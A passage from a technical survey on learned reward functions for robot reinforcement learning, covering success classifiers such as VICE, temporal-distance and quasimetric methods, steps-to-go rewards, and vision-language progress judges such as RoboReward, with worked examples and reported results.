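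These policies maximised the probability of success at every step. VICE can also maximise the probability that success happens at least once, which suits tasks where the robot only has to reach the goal. Fu and colleagues compared the two objectives on an arm that throws a block, using hand-written probabilities. The block's average distance from its target was about the same under both, but its closest approach was 0.25 with the "at least once" objective and 0.36 with the "every step" objective.

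### Asking a person about the highest-rated states

VICE was impractical on a physical robot. Its policy could learn only from fresh rollouts, so it needed millions of steps. Few users would also want to supply 10,000 success images. Singh and colleagues switched to an off-policy algorithm and drew the classifier's failure examples from the whole replay buffer. They also replaced most of the success images with a few questions to the user.

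At fixed intervals, an extension of VICE takes the states visited since its last question, picks the one with the highest predicted probability of success, and asks the user whether it is a success. If the user says yes, the algorithm adds the state to the success examples. Otherwise it changes nothing, because VICE already treats the state as a failure.

A common alternative is to ask for labels on the states where the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well. It improves accuracy around the boundary between success and failure, but false positives do damage in high-scoring states because the policy seeks those states out. Failures are also easy to find without help, while successes are rare early in training.

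The user's answers partly offset the classifier's tendency to give real successes low scores. Without them, a book placed in a slot that the user's images don't show would count only as a failure. A single confirmation from the user adds it to the positive examples. But the algorithm queries the user only about states with high scores, so the user may never get to label a real success with a low score.

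Singh and colleagues also smoothed the classifier with mixup, which trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. The output then changes more gradually between failure and success, which gives the policy more guidance. In simulation, mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball but made pushing slightly worse.

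A physical robot arm learned three tasks directly from camera images. The user supplied 80 images of success for each task. Pushing a mug onto a coaster took 25 questions and about 90 minutes of training, draping a cloth over a box took 50 questions and four hours, and shelving a book took 75 questions and three hours. The table shows success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
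|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth over box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book onto shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Ten trials are too few to separate similar methods, but a method that never succeeded at any task, as with the fixed classifier, is clearly worse than one that always did. The combination also did best in simulation, where each task had only 10 success images and five training runs per method. The draping task shows why the reward has to come from images. A reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position taught the arm to move there in a straight line, which left the cloth undraped.

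### One classifier for many goals

Each of these classifiers recognises only one task, so moving the target for the red box would require new images. A goal-conditioned classifier takes an outcome s and a goal g and outputs the probability that they match. In principle, it could handle any photograph the user supplies as a goal. Labelled pairs are hard to find, however, because relabelling only pairs an outcome with itself.

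Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, get their labels from timing. Their method, GCSL-NF, adds negative feedback to GCSL, which imitates relabelled rollouts. It trains a similarity function on three kinds of pairs:

- Two states from the same rollout, usually only a few steps apart, are a positive pair.
- Two states from the same rollout that are more than n steps apart are a negative pair. The main experiments used n = 5.
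- Two states from different rollouts are also a negative pair.

The similarity function supplies training labels for a second network rather than serving as a reinforcement-learning reward. The second network predicts whether an action will lead to a goal, and the robot uses these predictions to choose its actions. Suppose the user wanted the box at 40 cm and the rollout left it at 25 cm. GCSL would use the recorded actions only as an example of reaching 25 cm. GCSL-NF also labels them for the 40 cm goal with the similarity between the two positions, which might be 0.05. This low label makes the robot less likely to repeat those actions when the goal is 40 cm.

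Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased a simulated agent by first training it to move right, then asked it to reach goals in every direction. GCSL never recovered from this bias, because relabelling turned each rightward rollout into a successful demonstration of moving right. GCSL-NF recovered almost completely. In a separate test with an obstacle, training on both relabelled and original goals worked best. With relabelled goals alone the policy got stuck, and with original goals alone it learned slowly.

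GCSL-NF was also the only method that reliably learned a simplified pushing task with discrete actions. In a standard pushing task with continuous actions, it did about as well as another method that learns by contrasting states, while GCSL and hindsight experience replay failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues had used hindsight experience replay to train an arm to push a box almost perfectly, so the method's failure here may be due more to the training set-up than to the method itself. All of these tests were simulated, and none used camera images.

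Labelling pairs by timing introduces systematic errors about whether a goal was reached. A mug held just above a coaster may be two steps away from resting on it, so the two states form a positive pair, although only the second is a success. The similarity function therefore learns to accept some of the near misses that it is most important to reject. Two rollouts that both leave a box exactly on its mark can supply a negative pair only because they are different rollouts. The arm's pose also changes little within a few steps, so a matching pose is evidence for a positive pair whether or not the user cares about the pose.

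More rollouts wouldn't correct these labels, because rollouts contain no information about what the user considers a success. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the function can confuse unrelated places that look alike. This was most visible when the agent observed its surroundings through a laser scanner instead of receiving its coordinates.

### Classifiers on physical robots since 2024

Most recent hardware systems have gone back to one classifier per task. SERL, a software package for training physical robots, offers both an ordinary classifier and VICE. Luo and colleagues used ordinary classifiers for routing a cable into a clip and for moving an object between two bins. Training the policies took 31 minutes for the cable and 105 minutes for the bins, where the robot also had to learn to put the object back. The policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

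By contrast, Singh and colleagues' physical arm never succeeded at any task with a fixed classifier. The most likely reason for the difference is that each SERL policy had 20 human demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from such prior data. A policy that starts near the right behaviour needs to explore less, so it has fewer chances to find states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

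*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL in which a person can take over the arm during training. To train the classifier, an operator typically collects 200 success images and 1,000 failure images by steering the robot through the task about ten times, which takes about five minutes. The operator records more if the classifier makes obvious mistakes. Accuracy on separate test images is generally above 95%. Policies reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting a memory module and assembling a shelf, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies that imitated the same amount of human data averaged 49.7%.

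A classifier that is 95% accurate on individual images can still reward most failed attempts. A 10-second attempt recorded at ten images per second contains 100 images. If the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of failure images at random, a failed attempt would have a 99% chance of earning at least one false reward. Requiring two accepted images in a row would cut this to about 21%. Real errors tend to persist from one image to the next, so requiring a second image helps less than this calculation suggests.

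Designers set strict conditions for giving a reward. *PAKT* (2026) describes classifiers for four assembly tasks that give a reward only when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85. Each classifier uses wrist-camera images and a small pretrained vision network with fixed weights. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires a probability above 0.95 on two consecutive images.

The threshold can also come from data. *GroundedDream* (2026) uses 80 rollouts of an already trained policy for each real task: 50 to train the classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. The classifier's examples of failure therefore come from a policy's real mistakes, as in VICE, but each rollout is labelled as a success or failure, so successful ones aren't treated as failures. In simulation, with far more training data, the classifiers recognised 268 of 276 successes. But 15 test rollouts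 are too few to establish that a classifier is reliable, because one that misjudged a tenth of all rollouts would still have about a 21% chance of making no errors on them.

### Correcting the classifier during training

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a classifier with 95% precision before training can still produce many false positives and false negatives on the robot once the policy starts to learn. The usual remedies are to collect more images with a random policy and to add hand-written rules, both of which take a lot of work. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the operator corrects the classifier's errors with a foot pedal, and the classifier retrains whenever new corrections arrive. The resulting policies did well on eight real-world tasks. The paper's ablations removed parts of the policy's training objective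 but kept the corrections, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

EvoHIL updates its classifier throughout training but accepts only human confirmations as positives. Every other image counts as a provisional failure, even if the classifier itself has just paid a reward for it. This prevents a false positive from becoming a positive example in the next update and reinforcing itself. The cost is that successes the operator didn't confirm also count as failures, much as they do in VICE. Zhang and colleagues write this as

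Pr(confirmed | image) = q(image) · Pr(success | image)

where q is the probability that the operator confirms a success shown in that image. If q is the same for all images, the classifier underestimates success but still ranks images correctly. If the operator confirms 90% of successes in bright light and 60% in dim light, it learns to give equally good results different scores. To limit sudden changes, the system adopts an update only if it is more than 92% accurate on held-out images, with successes and failures weighted equally, and then moves the classifier's weights just a tenth of the way towards it.

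In a task where an arm pushed candy and the scene changed twice during training, the updated classifier agreed with the operator's labels about 96% of the time by the end. The original classifier's agreement fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. These figures are from one run, and the test images came from the data collected for training. The operator's labels can miss real successes, so the classifier's true accuracy could be higher or lower.

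All this correction requires someone to watch the robot. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that constant supervision limits how long and how widely robots can train, because operators tire, react late and are expensive. Its system removes the person from the training loop. If a classifier covers only one task, the labelling must also be repeated for each new task.

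## Learning how many steps separate two situations

The timing of events in a robot's recordings provides training labels that no person has to supply. If a rollout shows the red box at 10 cm at step 3 and at 25 cm at step 8, the robot took five steps to get from the first situation to the second. Every pair of moments in a rollout gives such an example. A network trained on these examples can estimate the *temporal distance*, the number of time steps needed to get from one situation to another. The reward can then rise as the estimated number of steps to the goal falls. Unlike distance in an embedding trained to reconstruct images, temporal distance is large between two situations on opposite sides of a wall, because going around the wall takes time.

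In 1993, Kaelbling's DG-learning stored the number of steps between two situations in a table. Newer methods estimate this number from camera images and differ mainly in how they treat attempts that never reach the goal.

### Dynamical distance learning

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, define the distance from situation s to situation s′ under a policy π as

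d(s, s′) = E[ j − i | s_i = s, s_j = s′, j ≥ i ]

This is the average number of steps π took to get from s to s′, over the rollouts that visited s and later s′. A network learns it by ordinary regression, with i a random step of a rollout and j a random later step:

loss = ½ · E[ ( d(s_i, s_j) − (j − i) )² ]

GCSL uses the same pairs of moments to find actions to imitate, while distance learning uses only the number of steps between them. In a rollout of T steps, a pair that starts at step i can be at most T − i steps apart, so the estimates are somewhat too low for distant goals. Hartikainen and colleagues did not find this a major limitation.

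The distance belongs to a particular policy, since a clumsy arm may need 20 steps where a skilled one needs 6. Training therefore alternates between the distance and the policy:

1. Run the current policy and store the rollout.
2. Train the distance network on recent rollouts. Older ones would measure the speed of older policies.
3. Choose a goal g from the situations the robot has recently reached.
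4. Train the policy with −d(s, g) as the reward at every step, then return to step 1.

The algorithm chooses a goal that the robot can already reach because the distance network is only reliable for situations like those in its training data, and because a robot that gets to a known goal quickly can spend the rest of the rollout exploring around it. The algorithm can pick the most distant situation reached so far without a user's help, or it can show a user the final situations of several recent rollouts and make the user's favourite the next goal.

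Hartikainen and colleagues tested the second option on a physical robot hand with nine joints, which had to turn a valve by 180 degrees using images of 32 × 32 pixels. The hand learned this in eight hours, with a person answering 10 queries during the first four. It performed comparably to training with a manually shaped reward computed from the valve's true angle, and to VICE with 20 images of the finished task. Answering a query takes one button press, whereas a VICE user has to set the valve to its final position and photograph it.

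The policy learned a simulated version of the task from either positions or images, but failed with both when a Q-learning-style update replaced the regression. Hindsight experience replay, which gives a reward of −1 per step, learned from positions but not from images. Hartikainen and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots with 100 queries, which a program answered by choosing the situation furthest forward. On all but one task, this beat an earlier preference-based method that used 750 queries, although the earlier method also had a less efficient learning algorithm.

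### Counting only the attempts that arrived

The average in the definition excludes every rollout that aimed for s′ but never reached it, because such a rollout has no gap j − i. Suppose a hard push from one situation gets the box to its target in 5 steps one time in ten, and otherwise knocks it onto the floor, where the arm can't reach it. From another situation, a gentler route always takes 8 steps. The distances are 5 and 8, so the risky situation scores better, and its distance would still be 5 if the push worked only one time in a thousand. The same kind of selection causes hindsight experience replay to overrate a lucky push across a wet patch.

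Hartikainen and colleagues describe this flaw themselves, with the example of a short path that may end in a trap and a longer one that is always safe. They therefore advise against simply choosing the action that leads to the smallest distance. Their method adds up the distances over the whole rollout, so a failed push keeps lowering the policy's reward for as long as the box is on the floor.

Over ten time steps in the two situations above, the gentle route has a total penalty of 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36. A hard push that works has a penalty of 5 + 4 + … + 1 = 15. If the push fails at once, the penalty is 5 for the first step plus nine times the estimated distance from the floor to the target. If that estimate is 30, the penalty for failure is 275, and the average for the hard push is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 275 = 249. If the estimate is 2, the average is only about 22, which is lower than the gentle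 route's 36, so the policy should choose the hard push.

The repair thus depends on the distance network estimating a distance above 3.7 for the fallen box in this example. That threshold is low, but no rollout in the training data went from the floor to the target, so the network has to extrapolate from situations that look similar.

Adding up the distances also helped in the simulated valve task, where every action had a fixed outcome, so there was no risk to avoid. A policy that greedily minimised the distance failed to learn, and Hartikainen and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

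### Estimating the chance of arriving

A more direct repair is to let failed attempts lower the score. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, estimate how likely the robot is to be at the goal at a random moment in the future. The moment lies Δ steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^Δ, so near moments count for more than distant ones. If the robot arrives after k steps and stays, the chance of finding it at the goal is γᵏ. With γ at 0.9, the order of the two situations reverses:

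| Situation | Dynamical distance | Chance of being at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 5 steps, one time in ten | 5 | 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.06 |
| Always arrives in 8 steps | 8 | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 |

C-learning obtains this number from a classifier. The classifier receives a situation, an action and a second situation, and predicts whether the second one came from later in the same rollout or from a random moment in the data. Its best possible output follows from the same algebra as the VICE classifier's:

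C = p₊(g | s, a) / ( p₊(g | s, a) + p(g) )

Here p₊ is the chance of being at g in the future, and p(g) is how common g is in the data. Dividing C by 1 − C gives p₊ / p(g). If g makes up 2% of the data, this ratio is about 3 for the risky situation and 22 for the safe one. The policy only compares actions for the same goal, so p(g) doesn't affect its choice.

When positions vary continuously, p₊ and p become probability densities, because an exact position almost never occurs twice. Eysenbach and colleagues use this to criticise relabelling with an exact-match reward, such as the indicator reward of Lin, Baweja and Held. If outcomes are random and continuous, the true Q-function for that reward is zero everywhere. Relabelling produces learned values above zero, but these are neither expected rewards nor probability densities. They can still guide a robot well, as the rope-pushing results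 showed, but it is unclear what they measure.

The classifier as described so far only predicts the future of the policy that collected the data. A second version can learn from old rollouts, using a relation much like the Bellman equation:

p₊(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(next situation is g) + γ · E[ p₊(g | next situation and action) ]

The next action comes from the current policy, so the estimate describes what that policy would do. On simulated robot tasks, C-learning was competitive with earlier goal-reaching methods and predicted future situations more accurately.

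Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, simplify the method by dropping the recursion. One encoder φ turns a situation and action into an embedding, another encoder ψ does the same for a goal, and the score is their inner product:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Training raises the score when g comes from later in the same rollout and lowers it when g comes from elsewhere. The optimal score is log( p₊(g | s, a) / p(g) ), which, for a given goal, ranks actions as a Q-function would. The policy can therefore pick the action with the highest score, with no need to learn a reward and then a Q-function from it.

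Contrastive reinforcement learning was the only method tested that learned to carry a simulated object from one bin to another when given exact positions as input. When given images, it succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts at this task and at pushing, but hindsight experience replay, imitation of relabelled rollouts and a learned model of future situations made no progress on either task.

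With this simplification, the score pools rollouts that pursued different goals, so it estimates how often the robot ends up at g under its average behaviour, rather than how often it would when trying to reach g. The proof that training improves the policy requires a filter to discard rollouts that would have been much more or less likely under the relabelled goal. Eysenbach and colleagues left this filter out of their main experiments because it could make the results worse. A combination of contrastive learning and C-learning was consistently among the best methods.

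### Dropping a box and lifting it

The number of steps between two situations can depend on the direction. An arm holding a box above the floor can drop it in one step, but reaching down, gripping the box and lifting it again may take 12. The distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions, so both step counts have to be approximated by one number. If the data contain the two movements equally often, 6.5 gives the smallest squared error. An arm that should be holding the box would then lose only about half as much reward for dropping it as it would if the reward used the true distance of 12 steps.

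The regression in dynamical distance learning takes an ordered pair of situations, so it can predict 1 step in one direction and 12 in the other. But its predictions aren't guaranteed to satisfy another property of real travel times, the *triangle inequality*, which means the shortest route from A to C can't be longer than the shortest route through B.

The triangle inequality is useful when no recording joins two situations. Suppose one rollout moves the box from A to B in 3 steps, and another moves it from B to C in 4. Regression on pairs from the same rollout has no label for the distance from A to C. Contrastive learning can even use C as an example of a situation that A doesn't lead to. The triangle inequality limits the distance from A to C to 7 steps.

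Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, build the inequality into the network. A *quasimetric* is a distance that is 0 from any point to itself and satisfies the triangle inequality, but may differ between the two directions. They prove that the lowest costs of travelling between situations always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric describes the lowest costs of some task. A network that can only output quasimetrics therefore rules out many wrong answers and no right ones. If each step costs 1, their training objective is

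maximise E[ d(s, g) ] over random pairs, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the gap between them equals the length of that chain. The objective gives 7 steps from A to C, provided there is no shorter route. Adding a rollout that took 15 steps from A to C would not change this result, whereas regression would learn 15 from that rollout.

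In one test, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, and all the data came from random driving. Of the methods compared, only quasimetric learning recovered the true distances accurately, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its asymmetry. When learning from fixed data in mazes, it scored over 37% higher than the best alternative.

Their derivation assumes that each action has one fixed outcome. Without that assumption, the conditioning flaw comes back. If the hard push ever worked, the data includes each of its five steps, and each step's distance is limited to 1, so the distance from the risky situation is at most 5, however often the push failed. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) handles random outcomes by starting from contrastive learning instead. A change of variables turns the learned features into a distance that obeys the triangle inequality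 even when outcomes are random. In the paper's experiments, the resulting algorithm could stitch together parts of different rollouts, and it sometimes learned faster than earlier methods, including quasimetric ones.

### Distances from videos of people

Videos of people handling objects are far more plentiful than robot rollouts. They don't record which actions a robot would have to take, but regression on time gaps doesn't need them. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) used 220,847 clips of people doing things such as pushing a computer mouse across a desk or moving a book. The clips last four seconds on average, and most come from handheld cameras.

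HOLD, a learned comparator, has two versions. HOLD-R takes three recent frames and a goal frame and predicts how many frames remain until the goal. HOLD-C trains an embedding in which frames less than 0.2 seconds apart lie close together and frames more than 0.4 seconds apart lie further apart. HOLD-C's distance is the same in both directions, so only HOLD-R can represent the difference between dropping and lifting an object. If a person works twice as fast as the robot, the predicted times will be wrong, but the reward can still be useful if it puts the situations in the right order.

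The reward for arriving at s′ is

r = −max( 0, d(s′, g) − d(g, g) ) / T

where T is a scaling constant. The correction d(g, g) should be zero, since a situation is no distance from itself, but people often idle at the end of a clip. If the last 11 frames look identical, the average gap between two of them is 4 frames, and the network learns that a finished task is 4 frames from being finished.

Alakuijala and colleagues tested HOLD on five tasks with simulated robot arms, none of which appear in the videos. They scaled down its reward so that it would not outweigh the true success reward of 1, then added the two together. Training was up to 18 times faster than with the success reward alone. On some tasks the learned reward could replace the success reward. As in dynamical distance learning, penalising the remaining distance at every step worked better than rewarding each reduction in it,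 possibly because the differences between neighbouring frames are noisy.

VIP (value-implicit pre-training), from the same period, also provides a visual reward that isn't tied to one task. In their survey, Liang and colleagues describe it as a goal-conditioned value representation. If each step gives a reward of -1, that value is minus the number of steps left. It learns its embedding by contrasting frames over time, much like HOLD-C. Alakuijala and colleagues point out that VIP doesn't account for asymmetry either.

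### Why elapsed time is not achievement

The time left until the goal is a good label when every recording shows steady, direct progress, but real recordings contain pauses, mistakes and second attempts. Suppose an operator grips the box after 4 seconds, drops it after 6, hesitates until 12, grips it again at 15 and puts it in place at 20. The label is 15 seconds at the 5-second mark, when the box is in the gripper, and 12 seconds at the 8-second mark, when the box is lying on the table. The dropped box is therefore labeled as closer to the goal than the gripped one. The label also keeps decreasing during the pause, when nothing is happening.

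A network averages over many recordings, so a few such errors do little harm. If most operators finish 5 seconds after gripping the box, the network will still estimate a short remaining time for gripped boxes. The errors matter when a mistake is common or follows a pattern. Recordings of successful work also tend to contain few mistakes, so they give little evidence of how much time a mistake adds. Liang and colleagues note that time labels provide no specific signal for motions that have no effect or for progress that the robot later loses.

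Differences in operator speed cause a separate problem. If one operator needs 5 seconds to finish from a certain situation and a more careful one needs 15, regression averages them to 10, although the task is equally far along in both cases. A policy that minimises the estimate will also act more like the hurried operator. This may not matter for a box on a table, but a slow final approach may be the only way to fit a peg into a tight hole.

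If the goal fixes the arm's pose as well as the task's outcome, the step count can include irrelevant time spent reaching that pose. A finished task may then still count as many steps away, as it did in the cube experiment of Vélez García and colleagues. Recent large models mostly take the goal as a written instruction, which does not fix the pose.

### Rewarding each step towards the goal

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on recordings of people operating robots. It learned two things from them: which action to take next, and how many steps remain until the goal. The second prediction, called *steps-to-go*, then served as the reward when the robot practised alone:

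r = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

Here d is the mean of the predicted distribution of steps. An action that reduces d from 12 steps to 9 gets a reward of 3, and undoing it gets a reward of −3. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Ghasemipour and colleagues used, the round trip yields a total reward of only 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. Holding the box just short of its place yields no reward. The attempt ends and counts as a success once d falls below a very small number of steps. This test worked much more reliably than training the model to make a separate yes-or-no prediction of success.

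The step count is the number of steps the human operators would need, so the policy learns to seek situations from which they usually finished soon. The policy can still become faster than the operators. In a small navigation example, every training route passed through five unnecessary waypoints. A policy that copied the routes kept the detours, but further practice with the steps-to-go reward soon brought it close to the shortest path.

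The main physical test used robots that push blocks across a table, following written instructions. Robots trained by imitation alone succeeded in about 62–63% of attempts, whether training used 20% or 80% of the available recordings. About 20 hours of practice, which added roughly 3% more attempts, raised this to 87–88%. One person supervised three or four robots at once and intervened mainly when a block fell off the table or needed shuffling.

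The reward also worked for an object that never appeared in the robot recordings. Two robots practised pushing a toy banana, which spins when pushed in the wrong place, and their success rate rose from about 63% to 85% in eight hours. Much of this success seems to come from the model's earlier training on images and text. In simulation, reward models that had not been trained on images and text together produced clearly worse policies, and those trained from random weights barely helped when robot data were scarce.

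In a simulated task where two arms fit a peg into a socket, the model's predicted number of steps jumped when a gripper dropped the peg, and the predicted distribution split into several peaks, for quicker and slower recoveries. But none of the cameras could show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small reward for true success.

The conditioning flaw also applies here, because each training pair comes from a recording that reached the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that failures outside the recordings are a problem, especially if no recording shows how to recover from them. They also found that success can peak and then fall as practice continues. They suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward, which would be a form of exploitation, but they have not established the cause. The copy of the model that computes the reward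 stays frozen throughout practice, so it can't learn from the new situations the policy reaches.

### Time labels at scale

Because time labels cost nothing, they suit very large collections of recordings. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained a model on more than 7,000 hours of robot, simulator and first-person human video, cut into about 3 million clips with instructions. For a frame at time t, the label is

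v = max( 0, t_G − t )

where t_G is the moment of completion. Many recordings run on after the task is done, so t_G often has to come from a rule that trims a fixed share or length from the end. If the rule leaves in 3 seconds of the arm withdrawing, the model learns that a finished task has 3 seconds to go.

A model that receives several frames at once can predict these labels without looking at the task. If the frames are evenly spaced and in order, the remaining time falls by the same amount from each to the next, and a smooth downward line fits almost every training clip. Such a model would report steady progress even while the robot dropped the box. RynnValue's training removes these shortcuts:

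- It picks eight frames at irregular times, so the spacing gives nothing away.
- It shuffles the frames in half of the training examples, and in most of the others it lets the order jump backwards now and then.
- It prevents the model from using its estimate for one frame when it makes the next.

The model also predicts the time difference between neighbouring frames, which is negative when the order jumps back in time, and describes the video in words.

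Huang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts by unfamiliar robots. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly.

| Version | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 |
| Without verbal descriptions | 0.622 |
| Without separating the estimates | 0.611 |
| Without time differences between frames | 0.578 |
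| Evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| Without shuffling | 0.159 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.704 means that about 85% of the pairs were in the right order, and 0.159 means about 58%. Robometer, which also learns from comparisons between attempts, scored 0.655, and a version trained only on progress scored 0.292. Good time labels are not enough by themselves, since the same labels gave nearly useless rankings when the model could exploit the order or spacing of the frames.

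To train policies, Huang and colleagues add the estimate to a reward for true success, which a person supplies:

r = κ · ( v_t − γ · v_{t+1} ) + ( 0 if this step completes the task, −1 otherwise )

With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, cutting the estimate from 12 seconds to 10 gives 0.1 × (12 − 9.9) − 1 = −0.79. Slipping back from 10 to 14 gives −1.39. A term of this form, known as potential-based shaping, changes how quickly a policy learns but, in theory, not which policy is best. Errors in v can therefore slow training without making a failure score higher than a success. This protection depends on the person's success labels.

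The tests used four tasks on a physical two-armed robot, including serving a steak with a spatula and putting a box in a drawer. RynnValue's training data included none of these tasks. The table shows average success over 80 attempts.

| Reward | Learning from fixed recordings | Further practice on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success labels only | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| Success labels and Robometer | 63.8% | 52.5% |
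| Success labels and RynnValue | 82.5% | 72.5% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because practice began from a different mix of policies and three of the practice tasks had varying object positions. On the drawer task, practice raised success only moderately, from 50% to 65% with Robometer and to 70% with RynnValue. Both models used only outside views, in which a secure grip and a poor one can look the same.

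That weakness caused more harm when Huang and colleagues used RynnValue to discard low-quality parts of the recordings before training one policy to imitate all four tasks. Average success rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, but success on the drawer task fell from 40% to zero, probably because the filter removed useful segments. With time labels, the fastest route also counts as the best. Huang and colleagues propose adding penalty terms for energy, safety and precision, which a recording's timestamps do not measure.

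## Using vision-language models to judge task progress

The steps-to-go reward worked partly because its model had already been trained on images and text, and later reward models rely on such training much more. A vision-language model already links words such as "drawer" and "stack" to what a camera records, so a user can specify a task by typing "push the red box onto the mark" instead of photographing the goal or labelling examples. Some models also accept a picture of the goal or a demonstration. One such model can score many tasks, whereas each success classifier covered only one.

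Ordinary training on images and text does little to teach vision-language models to measure. The caption "a robot pushing a red box" fits equally well whether the box is on its target or eight centimetres short of it. Much of the work on these reward models has therefore gone into finding or creating examples of robots failing.

### From captions to percentages

The earliest versions used a pretrained model as it was. CLIP, a widely used one, has an encoder for images and another for text, and its training places each picture close to its own caption. The reward for image s under instruction l can then be the similarity of the two embeddings:

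r(s, l) = cos( e_image(s), e_text(l) )

VLM-RM, a method surveyed by Liang and colleagues, scores an image by its similarity to a description. RoboCLIP scores a video of the robot's attempt by its similarity to a demonstration or a description. Either score can serve as a graded reward, or a threshold can turn it into a yes-or-no verdict.

These rewards still compare embeddings, so they can miss a small gap between the box and its mark while reacting strongly to a changed lamp. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Yuheng* that such similarities often lack a calibrated scale from 0 to 1 and become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or type of robot changes.

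Larger vision-language models can answer questions, so a program can prompt one to estimate how far a task has advanced. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives a general-purpose model the frames of a video and prompts it to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each. GVL shuffles the frames, as RynnValue's training does, so that the model cannot infer progress from their order.

Even so, the answers can be poor. In Robometer, Liang and colleagues ran GVL with GPT-5 mini on successful videos from unfamiliar scenes. The correlation between its scores and elapsed time was only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. The survey later tested GVL with a much newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on real robot rollouts that included failures. It detected 42% of the moments when the robot lost progress, but only 17% of the losses it reported were real.

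Other researchers trained models specifically to judge progress. ReWiND adds reversed videos to its training data so that the data include falling as well as rising progress. Robo-Dopamine compares images from before and after a movement and outputs the change in progress as a number between −1 and 1. A program can then chain these changes into a progress score for the whole rollout.

### Relabelling successes as failures

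Reward models are hard to train on robot recordings because few of the recordings show failures. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from many laboratories, consists mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on this collection could give every video in it the top score and almost always be right.

RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, creates the missing failures by pairing successful rollouts with instructions that they did not carry out. This method, which they call "inverse-HER", reverses hindsight relabelling, which gives a failed rollout a goal that it did achieve.

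A five-level scale records how far the robot's behavior falls short of each new instruction. The last column of the table gives made-up instructions for a video in which the arm pushes the red box onto its mark.

| Score | Final state in the video | Example of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no success | Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed | "Open the drawer" |
| 2, minimal progress | A small change in the right direction, far from sufficient | "Put the red box on the top shelf" |
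| 3, partial completion | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet | "Push the red box into the tray" |
| 4, near completion | The right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet | "Push the red box onto the mark with its label facing the camera" |
| 5, perfect completion | Every requirement is met | "Push the red box onto the mark" |

Writing thousands of such instructions by hand would take too long, so a chain of language models does it:

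1. A small text model corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instruction.
2. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second of the video and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. From this description, GPT-5 mini plans a different kind of failure for each score from 1 to 4. The plans may use only objects visible in the video, and the starting scene must not already satisfy them.
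4. The small text model writes one instruction for each score, starting from the lowest.
5. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video and the scale. If the set is inconsistent, the chain generates a new one.

A second method keeps the instruction but cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point, so the clip shows an unfinished attempt. GPT-5 mini checks the scores of these clips too.

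The chain is too slow to score attempts while a robot practises, so Lee and colleagues used its output to train smaller models that answer in one pass. These are versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The training set has 45,072 pairs of videos and instructions, including 7,337 from RoboArena, a project in which people score the real successes and failures of robot policies.

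The checking step may have removed some of the most useful failures. Its prompt gives "wrong object was handled" as an example of score 1, but later lists a wrong object as a reason for score 3. The checker must also reject a pair if the instruction's main object doesn't match the object in the video. Taken literally, that rule would reject the instruction "push the blue cup" paired with a video of the arm pushing the red box. Lee and colleagues do not report how many such pairs survived. If few did, this could help explain why RoboReward later gave high scores to robots that handled the wrong object.

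### How much the invented failures helped

Lee and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without some of the invented failures. They measured its error as the average number of levels between its score and the correct one.

| Training data | Error on the whole test set | Error on RoboArena rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
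| Without any invented failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on invented failures reduced the overall error by about 40%. RoboArena's real failures were not enough for other robots and scenes because they all come from one type of robot setup. A person had checked every score in the test set, and none of its tasks appeared in training.

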